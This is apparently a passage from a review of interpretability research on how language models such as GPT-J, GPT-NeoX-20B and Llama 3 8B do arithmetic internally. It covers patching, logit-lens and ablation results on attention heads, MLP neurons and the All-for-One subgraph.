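| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, fine-tuned | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The LLaMA and Goat figures cover only questions with one-digit answers, because LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into digits.

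The formula may exaggerate the fall. When r and r′ are the same number, both terms measure the change in the same probability, but with opposite signs, so they nearly cancel when the change is small. If the probability of "32" drops from 0.60 to 0.50, the IE is only 0.017. Weak sites therefore lose more of their share than strong ones. The peak's move from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18 is safer evidence, because each peak comes from comparing layers within one set of pairs.

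On the same-answer pairs, patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into the right one, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is also consistent with the later layers holding a finished result, which is right for both prompts, and the earlier ones holding operands that the model has not fully combined.

The three-operand rows come from questions such as "What is the sum of n₁ and the product of n₂ and n₃?". Pythia 2.8B answered 0.9 per cent of them correctly before fine-tuning and 39.7 per cent afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the only MLP with a notable effect at the last token was in the last layer. After fine-tuning, the site in the middle and late layers also appeared at that token. The control separates operands from result less cleanly here, because the late MLPs keep more than half of their share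 when the answer stays the same.

### Comparison with other tasks

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's late MLPs matter whenever the model outputs a number, or whenever it answers any question. In a retrieval task, where the prompt states how many of two kinds of item Paul has and asks for one of the numbers, the late MLPs' share of the effect was 8.7 per cent. In a factual task, with prompts about capitals, birthplaces and native languages, their share was 4.2 per cent, and the main effect came from early MLPs at the subject of the question.

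Layer 19 had the largest effect among the late MLPs on every task, so they also patched each of the 4,096 dimensions of that MLP's output separately. They call these dimensions neurons, although the word more often means the MLP's hidden units. They then compared the 400 dimensions with the largest effects on each task. Sums in numerals and sums in words shared 50 per cent of these dimensions. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22 to 23 per cent, and arithmetic and factual recall shared 9 to 10 per cent, about the 9.8 per cent expected by chance.

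These overlaps suggest that the model uses different parts of the same layer for different tasks. But they don't reflect the size of each effect, so two tasks could still share a few dimensions that matter far more than the other several hundred.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, ran into the same problem in a larger comparison of ten tasks in five recent models. They estimated how much each connection between components matters for a task and kept the top 2.5 per cent of connections as that task's circuit. The circuits for arithmetic in numerals and in number words were relatively similar, but they overlapped little with the circuits for tasks such as subject–verb agreement. The circuits for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" and for calculating it also differed, even though the expression was the same.

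Kisako and colleagues then tested whether a circuit found for one task could perform another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well, even though the two tasks' circuits overlapped little. This transfer weakened when they shrank each circuit to the smallest one that still did its own task. They conclude that language and arithmetic are largely separate in these models, but warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's performance.

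### What the 2023 map leaves open

Stolfo and colleagues patched the whole attention output of a layer, which combines 16 heads in GPT-J, and they name this as a limitation. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examined single heads in LLaMA 2 and found that fewer than 5 per cent of them matter much for arithmetic. These heads attend mostly to operands and operators. Disabling the key components cut accuracy by around 70 per cent.

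Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, returned to GPT-J with sums of numbers below 100. Patching 17 of the 448 heads at the last token had 80 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. They sorted the 20 most important heads by role. Eleven, nearly all in layers 9 to 14, attend to the operands and move them to the last token, affecting the answer mostly through later MLPs. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the finished sum to the logits. The other four do some of both. Attention in GPT-J therefore helps output the sum as well as move the operands, though the MLPs have a larger effect on the answer.

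The map also doesn't show how 25 and 7 become 32, only that information about the result matters at layers 19 and 20. Kantamneni and Tegmark took a step towards explaining the computation by describing how GPT-J represents a number. In their account, the stream at an operand's token holds the number as a position along a line and a point on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point. Patching in this fitted shape raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation.

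Kantamneni and Tegmark also separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. At the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 act mostly through later components and build up the same kind of representation for the sum as for the operands. MLPs 19 to 27 read this representation and write the answer. The peak at layers 19 and 20 in the 2023 map could have marked either the calculation of the sum or its conversion into an answer token. On this account, the peak falls at the start of the conversion. They could not isolate the operation that turns the two operands' circles into the sum's. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studies the calculation in Llama 3 8B through individual neurons.

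Another weakness is that GPT-J made many errors. In the 2023 tests, it got 69.3 per cent of additions right, 78.0 per cent of subtractions, 82.8 per cent of multiplications and 40.8 per cent of divisions. The averages include questions that the model gets wrong, so part of the map may reflect failed attempts. LLaMA, which answered 97.2 per cent of its easier questions correctly, showed the same contrast between the two sets of pairs, so errors alone can't explain the result.

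### A test in GPT-NeoX-20B

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) object in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* that this kind of patching only identifies modules that can produce the correct output, and cannot show the intermediate steps. They applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, reading the residual stream at the last token after each attention sublayer and each MLP. The prompts had the form "Please calculate 143 + 81 =".

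The first operand was the top token after attention at some layer in 49 per cent of the larger sums, and the second operand in 45 per cent. Neither was among the top tokens after any MLP. The correct sum appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became highly probable only in the last layer. For sums below 100, it appeared as early as layer 26.

They then intervened on attention at the last token. For the base prompt 78 + 62, they replaced one layer's attention output with that from 78 + 93, which changes an operand, or from 78 − 62, which changes the operator. Layers 12 to 19 carried the difference. At layer 14, changing the operator lowered the probability of the original answer by more than 30 per cent. So the first half of the 2023 route holds in a model more than three times the size of GPT-J, where attention in a limited band of layers brings the inputs to the last token well before the answer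 appears there. A stricter test on GPT-J itself also fits. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) preserved 65 per cent of its correct additions when only layers 9 to 16 could pass operands to the last token.

Some of the other conclusions rest on the logit lens alone. In 64 per cent of cases, only one of the two operands ever became the top token. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model applies a function to that operand while the other stays implicit. But the lens detects only information in the form the model uses for its output, so an operand stored as points on circles, as in GPT-J, could be fully present without becoming the top token.

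They also report that GPT-2 XL, which solved 8 per cent of the small additions and none of the large ones, has no such division of labour, since its predictions after attention and after the MLPs look much alike. GPT-2 XL is also less than a tenth of the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the comparison cannot establish that the division makes a model good at arithmetic.

The second half of the route, in which later MLPs use the information that attention brings, has less support in GPT-NeoX-20B. Baeumel and colleagues patched only attention outputs, and they note that further experiments would be needed to confirm this step. The evidence is better for GPT-J because Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of the operand-moving heads' effect passes through later components.

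## Llama-3-8B: from layers down to single neurons

The maps of GPT-J show where attention delivers the operands and which MLPs matter afterwards, but not what those MLPs do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied what they do by tracing the computation in Llama 3 8B down to single neurons. Their running example is "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158.

### From the map to 200 neurons per layer

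Nikankin and colleagues used prompts without the solved examples that preceded each question in the GPT-J experiments, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They patched one attention head or one MLP at a time, at one position, with its activation from a random source prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each patch with the same indirect-effect formula.

MLPs had larger effects than heads, and very few heads mattered. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, while multiplication needed 20. The source prompt changes both operands and often the operator, so a patch alone can't show which of them a head carries, but the attention patterns can help. Three heads serve all four operations, and each attends from "=" to a single token. A head in layer 2 attends to the operator, one in layer 15 to the second operand and one in layer 16 to the first. Baeumel and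 colleagues, who changed one operand at a time, found that the operands arrive at the same two layers.

To check that these heads copy only what belongs to the token itself, Nikankin and colleagues blocked the earlier attention that could have brought other information to the token's position. The circuit worked as well as before. By the time the heads copy an operand, the first layer's MLP has added numerical features to it. One neuron in that MLP fires for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170.

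To find where the answer appears, they trained a linear probe at every layer and position to pick it out of 1,000 possible numbers. The probes reached high accuracy only at "=", starting from layer 16. Naganna and colleagues trained similar probes on the same model and found a slightly later start, with accuracy passing 50 per cent at layer 19 and peaking at 92 per cent at layer 29. The answer therefore seems to become readable over several layers.

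The MLPs in those layers are the likely place where the model works out the answer. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here aₙ is the activation of neuron n on the current prompt, and vₙ is a fixed vector that the neuron writes into the residual stream, scaled by that activation. Nikankin and colleagues patched these neurons one by one at "=" and ranked them by effect. In each layer from 16 on, they could keep only the top 200 neurons, about 1.5 per cent, and replace the rest with their averages without losing much of the model's performance. (With whole MLPs, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.) The top neurons for two operations overlapped by only 54 per cent on average, so they analysed each operation's 3,200 neurons separately.

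### How weak votes add up to 158

They describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it and the answer tokens it promotes. They found the inputs by recording the neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300, and the tokens by applying the logit lens to its vector vₙ. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the tokens in that range. The table lists three more of their examples.

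| Neuron | Fires on | Number tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| layer 24, no. 12439 | subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 | numbers from 150 to 180 |
| layer 30, no. 8806 | subtractions with two equal operands | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| layer 29, no. 1647 | subtractions with a result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| layer 16, no. 10226 | additions with small operands | 922, 169, 322, 258 |

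Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic. The first three neurons in the table implement direct heuristics, because they promote plausible answers. The last neuron promotes numbers unrelated to small operands. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic and think such neurons mostly prepare features for later layers.

None of these rules is enough to find 158, but several together can be. Suppose that three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =" and that each adds 1 to the logits of the tokens it promotes:

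| Neuron promotes | 152 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| results from 150 to 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| results ending in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| results with a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Every wrong answer gets some support, but only 158 gets all three votes. In the model, hundreds of neurons contribute with different strengths, and their order matters little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorisation, since each neuron has memorised a rule rather than a particular sum. It is closer to an algorithm than the name suggests, because a range and a last digit can determine a number exactly. The votes would therefore be a correct method if every neuron fired exactly when it should.

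### Sorting the neurons into types

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues had to decide which neurons implement which heuristics. They looked through the activation patterns and defined five types by hand:

- Range: an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- Pattern: an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places.
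- Identical operands: the two operands are equal.
- Multi-result (division only): the neuron promotes a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A program then compared every top neuron with every heuristic of these types. If 1,000 prompts fit a heuristic, for example, the program took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron responded most strongly and counted how many also fit the heuristic. For direct heuristics, it ranked the prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's vector gives the correct answer. If the overlap was at least 0.6, the neuron received that heuristic as a label, and it could receive several. The researchers labelled 91 per cent of the top neurons for each operation this way and could identify no pattern in the rest.

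The 0.6 threshold allows a loose fit, because up to 400 of the neuron's 1,000 strongest prompts may break the rule. It is also stricter for some heuristics than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that responded at random would overlap with that heuristic by about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for results ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose the threshold by judging how many labels were wrong or missing at different values.

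The labels also depend on which patterns the program tests. A neuron that fires for operands from 105 to 205 is called a 100-to-200 neuron because the program tests only selected intervals. Neuron 1647 is labelled as promoting multiples of 8, but the ten tokens it promotes most are all multiples of 16. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect what people find recognisable, and other groupings are possible. Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, sort such neurons by the digit they help to write.

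*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes the opposite approach, defining the candidate heuristics from the task before looking inside any model. This makes it possible to measure which of several rival explanations best predicts a model's behaviour, including the explanation that it simply follows the correct rule. Nikankin and colleagues drew their labels from the neurons themselves, so they needed another way to test them and used ablations.

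### Removing one heuristic

If the neurons labelled with a heuristic implement it, removing them should reduce accuracy most on prompts that fit that heuristic. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, then set all the neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that fit, and usually fell less on the others.

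The model therefore still answered about two-thirds of the matching prompts correctly. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons do not activate on prompts that fit their heuristic, and the model uses several heuristics on every prompt. If we remove the range neuron from the example above, 158 and 258 are tied at two votes each, and any other neuron that promotes 158 can still break the tie. A mechanism with this redundancy should produce partial drops in accuracy.

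A partial drop could also mean that a label captures only part of what its neurons do. The more the remaining neurons compensate for a missing heuristic, the less its removal can show about that heuristic. The average drop is therefore consistent with a bag of heuristics, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on any particular one.

Zero ablation can also do damage unrelated to the lost information. Comparing two sets of prompts reduces this problem, because the same neurons are missing in both, but doesn't eliminate it. Neurons mostly get their labels because they respond strongly to matching prompts, so zeroing them changes the residual stream more on those prompts, whatever role they play there.

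Backup components may also hide part of the damage by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found such compensation between whole layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components already counteract others in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens when the component they oppose is removed, rather than compensation switching on in response to damage.

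They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. As they weakened the main signal step by step, 52 of the 81 later units they could test contributed more to the right verdict, roughly in proportion to the weakening. The knockout experiments in Llama 3 8B did not include a test for this kind of compensation. If it also occurs when arithmetic neurons are knocked out, the 29 points understate how much a heuristic contributes.

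### Removing the neurons that one prompt should need

In their other test, Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons from many heuristics at once. For each prompt, they listed the heuristics that its operands and result satisfy. For "226 − 68 =", the list includes "the first operand is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". They then zeroed the neurons that best matched the listed heuristics and checked whether the answer changed. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from heuristics that the prompt does not satisfy.

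Removing the predicted neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the random ones. The same was true in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. In Pythia, removing 25 predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in the finished model and in every earlier checkpoint tested, back to training step 23,000. The heuristics therefore don't seem to have replaced another method the model used earlier in training.

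This is better evidence for the account than the average drop of 29 points, because the labels predict which neurons a particular prompt depends on. But it supports the labels only as a group. The neurons that match a prompt are mostly active on it, while the random neurons may have been nearly inactive. A control group of equally active neurons would show how much the heuristics add to the prediction.

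### Why the model makes mistakes

On bare prompts with operands up to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications. Under the heuristic account, the errors may occur because some prompts match too few neurons, or because the matching neurons give the right answer too little support.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. They then calculated each prompt's total support for the right token by multiplying each heuristic neuron's activation by the logit its vector gives that token and summing the results. Correctly answered prompts had slightly more support.

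They conclude that weak support is the main reason for the errors. The evidence is thin because the difference was slight and the sample small. The total also leaves out support for the competing answers. In the voting example, 158 would lose with three votes if 168 received four, but would win with two if no other number received more than one.

### The same neurons for digits, words and code

All these experiments used sums written in digits. Naganna and colleagues tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for sums in digits, word problems and Python code. They listed the most important neurons for each format and kept those on all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included lower-ranked ones.

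In Llama 3 8B, researchers left the shared late-layer MLP neurons unchanged and replaced the activations of all the others in those layers with averages. The model still added and subtracted almost normally when they identified the shared neurons by comparing roughly the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the model has already delivered the operands.

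They also collected arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a different one. The transfer shows that the same late neurons can write the answer in either format. It doesn't show where the failed run went wrong, because late activations can carry a nearly finished answer and compensate for an earlier failure, such as one in moving the operands.

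The labels varied more across formats than the neurons did. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons separately in each format, using the same method and threshold as Nikankin and colleagues. Only 30.6 per cent of the neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with about 5 per cent at most expected by chance. The label sets usually overlapped, so most of these neurons respond to similar features in each format, but a label from one format is only a rough guide to what the neuron does in another.

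### Predicting single answers in 13 models

Models that do well with digits often fail on number words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits, 36.4 for English, 17.9 for Spanish and 6.8 for Italian.

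They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron without running each patch. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on two prompts by the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation (the gradient). They defined a model's numeric circuit as the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores on digits. For each sum in words, they then added up the scores of these neurons to see how strongly the model relied on the circuit.

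Models relied on the numeric circuit more for sums they got right. The median correlation between reliance and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Because attribution patching is an approximation, de Varda and colleagues also patched the circuit's real activations. Models were more likely to have solved a sum when the patch restored more of their original preference between two answers. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much larger than for random neurons.

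The measure predicts failure better than success, since a model that hardly used its numeric circuit almost always got the answer wrong, but heavy use did not guarantee a right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measure did at least as well as probes that de Varda and colleagues trained to predict correctness. In English, it explained about as much of the variation as the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.0 against 11.9 per cent), but in Spanish it explained far less (5.3 against 20.4 per cent). De Varda and colleagues did not examine what the neurons compute, so the result links right answers to a shared set of neurons but does not show that these neurons implement heuristics.

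### Arithmetic and language circuits

Most of the evidence suggests that neurons that handle sums in both digits and words are not simply neurons for processing text. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons with values from a different version of the problem.

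Removing the neurons for one formal-reasoning task cut accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 per cent on average, but on language, social and physical reasoning tasks by only 3.0 per cent. Removing the neurons for language tasks cut accuracy outside language by less than 0.5 per cent. "Formal reasoning" includes logic and code as well as arithmetic, so these figures don't isolate neurons used only for arithmetic. Some of the overlap with code is unsurprising because several code tasks ask for the output of functions that do arithmetic.

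Even if arithmetic has a separate circuit, language may not have a single one. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models and found little overlap between any two. Circuits for two grammar or vocabulary tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, only slightly more than the 0.11 between one of those tasks and a task such as recalling a capital city. However, the grammar and vocabulary circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed the rest. Han and colleagues found more overlap within language, but three of their eight language tasks are variants of the same rule, agreement between a determiner and its noun.

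The separation is also incomplete in Kisako and colleagues' comparison of arithmetic and language circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic circuit restored 0.58 of the full model's performance on arithmetic, and a circuit for naming categories, such as "flower" for roses, restored 0.34 on the same sums. The arithmetic circuit restored only 0.05 on the category task. In Gemma 2 2B, the arithmetic circuit restored 0.41 on arithmetic and the category circuit restored 0.09. How much of the arithmetic circuit also serves language therefore varies between models.

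## Llama-3-8B with most routes between tokens closed

The late neurons in Llama 3 8B can add only the operands that attention has already brought to the last token. By patching components one at a time, researchers had found heads that do this in two-operand sums. Mamidanna and colleagues instead gave the model sums of three numbers, "A + B + C =", and closed routes between tokens until it could no longer answer.

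Each operand was between 0 and 100 and each answer between 0 and 999, so every number was a single token. The prompt ended with a space after the equals sign, and the model predicted the answer at that last token. With all routes open, it got 99.4 per cent of the sums right.

### Three stages

They call the part of the model that remained the All-for-One subgraph. It divides the 32 layers, numbered from 0, into three stages:

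- In layers 0 to 14, no position receives information about the numbers at other positions.
- In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to all the others, but they cannot attend to one another.
- In layers 17 to 31, the last token computes the answer without reading the other tokens again.

For the first stage, they replaced the residual stream at each position t after layer 14 with an average:

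x̃ₜ = E[ m(x′, t, L) ], with x′ drawn from P(x | xₜ)

Here m(x′, t, L) is the stream at position t after the first L layers when the model runs on the prompt x′, and L is 15. E averages over prompts of the same type that have the original token, xₜ, at position t. This is a mean ablation conditional on the token, which Mamidanna and colleagues call context-aware mean ablation.

For the "20" in "42 + 20 + 15 =", the experimenter runs many prompts with 20 in the same position, such as "7 + 20 + 63 =" and "88 + 20 + 5 =", and averages the residual stream at "20". The average preserves the information that the token is 20 and that it is the second of three numbers in a sum, but removes the information about 42. An ordinary mean over all prompts would also remove the information about 20. Averaging changes nothing at "42", because the only thing before it is a fixed marker that opens every prompt.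 The last token is the same in every prompt, so its average runs over all three operands.

In the later stages, they closed routes by masking attention, which means setting a query–key score to minus infinity before the softmax so that the attention weight becomes zero. They always left attention to the opening marker in place because heads often put much of their attention on it, and removing it ruined the model's performance.

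They found the boundaries by closing one kind of route after another. They could extend the waiting stage through layer 14 with little loss, but including layer 15 made performance collapse. Stopping all the other tokens from attending to one another after the waiting stage did not reduce performance. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which the last token could attend to the others, and found that two were enough. The resulting subgraph solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model solved, a measure called faithfulness.

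Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary in this model using two-operand sums and different methods. In the earlier layers, patching the stream at every position except the last transferred the source prompt's answer about 99 per cent of the time, while in the later layers only patching the last position transferred it. Yan also zeroed the output of all attention from a given layer onwards. Accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent or more when the zeroing began just after the boundary, and fell to about zero when it began one layer earlier. Yan's text and tables differ by one layer on where the boundary is. According to the tables, layer 16 is the last layer whose attention matters, which agrees with the subgraph.

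The subgraph reveals less about the operators because all the prompts in an average have the same ones. The averages can therefore already contain the information that the task is, for example, A + B − C. The experiment shows when the operands have to reach the last token, but not when the plus and minus signs do.

### Other operations

Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the same subgraph, without adjusting it, on seven other tasks.

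| Task | Full model's accuracy | Subgraph's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% |

The score on A − B + C may be low because the full model has trouble with the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 97.7 per cent of these prompts right, the same subgraph keeps 96.7 per cent of the correct answers.

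In Llama 3.1 8B, the subgraph scores only 50.3 per cent on A × B, although the full model is right 93.7 per cent of the time. Multiplication probably depends on some of the closed routes, which would fit the earlier finding that its circuit needs more attention heads than those of the other operations.

Oddly, faithfulness was lower for A + B than for A + B + C. The prompt format may be the reason. The two-operand prompts had no spaces and ended in "=", and faithfulness rose to 100 per cent when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is" instead.

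The stages are less distinct in older models. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, performance stayed decent only if the waiting stage lasted no more than about 11 layers and the last token had access to the others for more than two layers. For Pythia, Mamidanna and colleagues chose nine waiting layers followed by seven layers of access, and this subgraph kept only 62 per cent of the correct additions.

### The heads that carry each operand

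Mamidanna and colleagues removed all 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 one at a time, taking out the least important remaining head and measuring again after each removal. With only five heads left, the subgraph still got 95.5 per cent of the A + B + C prompts right. Three of the five attend mainly to one operand each. When they repeated the procedure in the full model, with all other routes open, the last five heads were the same and accuracy was 98.8 per cent.

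In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) examined these heads one by one in the same model, Llama 3 8B, and on the same task. They used 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=" that the model answers correctly. In one test, they zeroed each head's output at the last token. In another, they replaced that output with the same head's output from a prompt where one operand had a different value.

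| Head | Operand | Accuracy with the head zeroed | Answer follows the source after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 16, head 21 | A | 19.2% | 98.0% |
| layer 15, head 13 | B | 37.4% | 47.5% |
| layer 15, head 3 | C | 74.7% | 2.0% |

The head for C, head 3, seems much less important than the other two because it has backups. Zeroing head 31 in layer 15 alone lowers accuracy only to 98.0 per cent. Zeroing head 3 alone lowers it to 74.7 per cent, zeroing head 31 as well lowers it to 41.4 per cent, and adding head 1 in layer 16 lowers it to 12.1 per cent. These three heads approximate the OR pattern. Patching head 3 alone rarely changes the answer, presumably because the backups still supply the original C.

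### Cutting one layer of the full model

The subgraph shows that two layers of access are enough when most other routes are closed. Mamidanna and colleagues tested separately whether the full model needs those layers. They changed only one layer, where they let the last token attend only to itself and the opening marker.

Cutting layer 15 caused a large drop on all eight tasks, and cutting layer 16 did so on six. The full model therefore depends on the same two layers as the subgraph. This had to be tested because a subgraph can work by a route that the full model hardly uses.

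Cutting layer 13 also hurt the full model on A − B + C and A − B − C. This does not fit with the subgraph, which scores 99.5 per cent on A − B − C even though layer 13 belongs to its waiting stage, when the last token receives no operands. Mamidanna and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps attention in layer 13 carries information about the two operators, which the cut would remove but the averages would preserve.

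### Four replacements that scored zero

Before settling on conditional averages, an experimenter might try simpler ways to keep the operands apart in layers 0 to 14. Mamidanna and colleagues tested four, leaving the later stages as they were:

- They copied each token's embedding directly to the end of the waiting stage.
- They averaged over prompts whose other tokens were random entries from the whole vocabulary.
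- They masked attention so that each token could attend only to itself and the opening marker.
- They ran each token through the layers by itself, with only the opening marker before it.

All four had a faithfulness of zero, even though they remove the same information about the other operands as the conditional averages do. The 99.5 per cent score shows that the model does not need to start combining operands before layer 15. A researcher who had tried only the third method, the most literal way to stop communication, could easily have concluded that it does.

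Mamidanna and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Copied embeddings and random contexts produce vectors unlike those the later layers normally receive, and the other two methods leave out the context of the sum. For instance, when the last token can attend only to itself and the marker, its stream contains nothing to indicate that the prompt is a sum, and the heads in layer 15 must compute their queries from that stream. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

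An ablation therefore gives weaker evidence when the model fails than when it still answers correctly. A correct answer shows that the model did not need the removed information, but a failure may be caused by the replacement value, as it was for the Pythia circuits that lost most of their accuracy under zero ablation.

The failures also limit what "waiting" can mean. Computing the conditional averages requires running the model normally, with attention between tokens in every layer, so the averages still include whatever early attention contributes to all sums of a given type. The model apparently needs some early attention, even though it can do without an exchange of operands before layer 15.

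### Word problems and code

All the tasks so far were bare expressions. Mamidanna and colleagues also wrote two-operand additions in words and in code, and the full model solves these almost perfectly.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Subgraph's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 99.9% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
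| John has A cookies and Jane has B; how many together? | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python code that sets a and b and prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The subtraction versions followed the same pattern, with 90.5 to 100 per cent on the direct requests and 2 per cent on both the word problem and the code. A circuit can thus reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour on one kind of prompt and almost none of it on another, even when the arithmetic is the same. The result on A + B + C supports a claim about prompts that state the calculation directly, but not a general claim about how Llama 3 8B adds.

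Mamidanna and colleagues think that word problems and code need more components to interpret the text. In the Python prompt, for example, the model has to connect the letters in "a + b" with the numbers assigned to them earlier. That could require moving information between tokens other than the last, which the subgraph blocks.

The subgraph closes many routes at once, and losing just one could ruin the answer, so the failure does not show that the model does the addition itself differently. Naganna and colleagues found late neurons in this model that work for digits, word problems and Python, but they left attention and the earlier layers intact. Both results would make sense if the routes that deliver the operands vary with the type of prompt while much of the later calculation stays the same.

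### Heads that point to the answer but are not needed

Mamidanna and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head. Only head 3 in layer 26 and head 18 in layer 28, both late in the model, consistently favoured the correct answer. Their attention patterns did not reveal their role, since both attend mostly to the opening marker.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the model needs the late heads. Through the lens, head 18 in layer 28 had the correct answer among its top three tokens on 45.5 per cent of prompts, and head 3 in layer 26 did on 39.4 per cent, the two highest rates among these heads. Removing either head left accuracy at 100 per cent.

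Through the lens, the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, gave the answer a mean logit of 15.67, but it also gave the three operands and their pairwise sums mean logits between 14.5 and 15.1. It seems to raise the logits of many numbers in the prompt's range. Zeroing it lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with 26 points for the MLP in layer 20, whose output rarely favoured the answer.

The two heads may still contribute in ways these tests miss. The backup heads for C also seemed unnecessary until the main one was removed, and other components may compensate for these two heads as well. Accuracy could also miss a contribution, because a head could raise the answer's logit without ever changing which token ranks first. But an output that favours the answer clearly doesn't show that a head is necessary to the circuit.

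Khan and colleagues built this set of tested roles to find out whether AI agents can explain circuits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, often because it made the easy mistake of treating logit-lens signals as causal.

### Where partial sums can form

The subgraph answers 42 + 20 + 15 correctly even though the stream at the "20" token never contains any information about 42. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore argue that Llama 3 8B does not compute 62 at "20", store it there and add 15 later, although a transformer could do so.

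This shows only that the model can do without a partial sum at an earlier position. The full model could still form one. Khan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the full model. When they cut only the link through which head 21 in layer 16 reads A, accuracy fell from 100 to 10.1 per cent. Accuracy should have fallen less if the model had a usable copy of A + B at the second operand.

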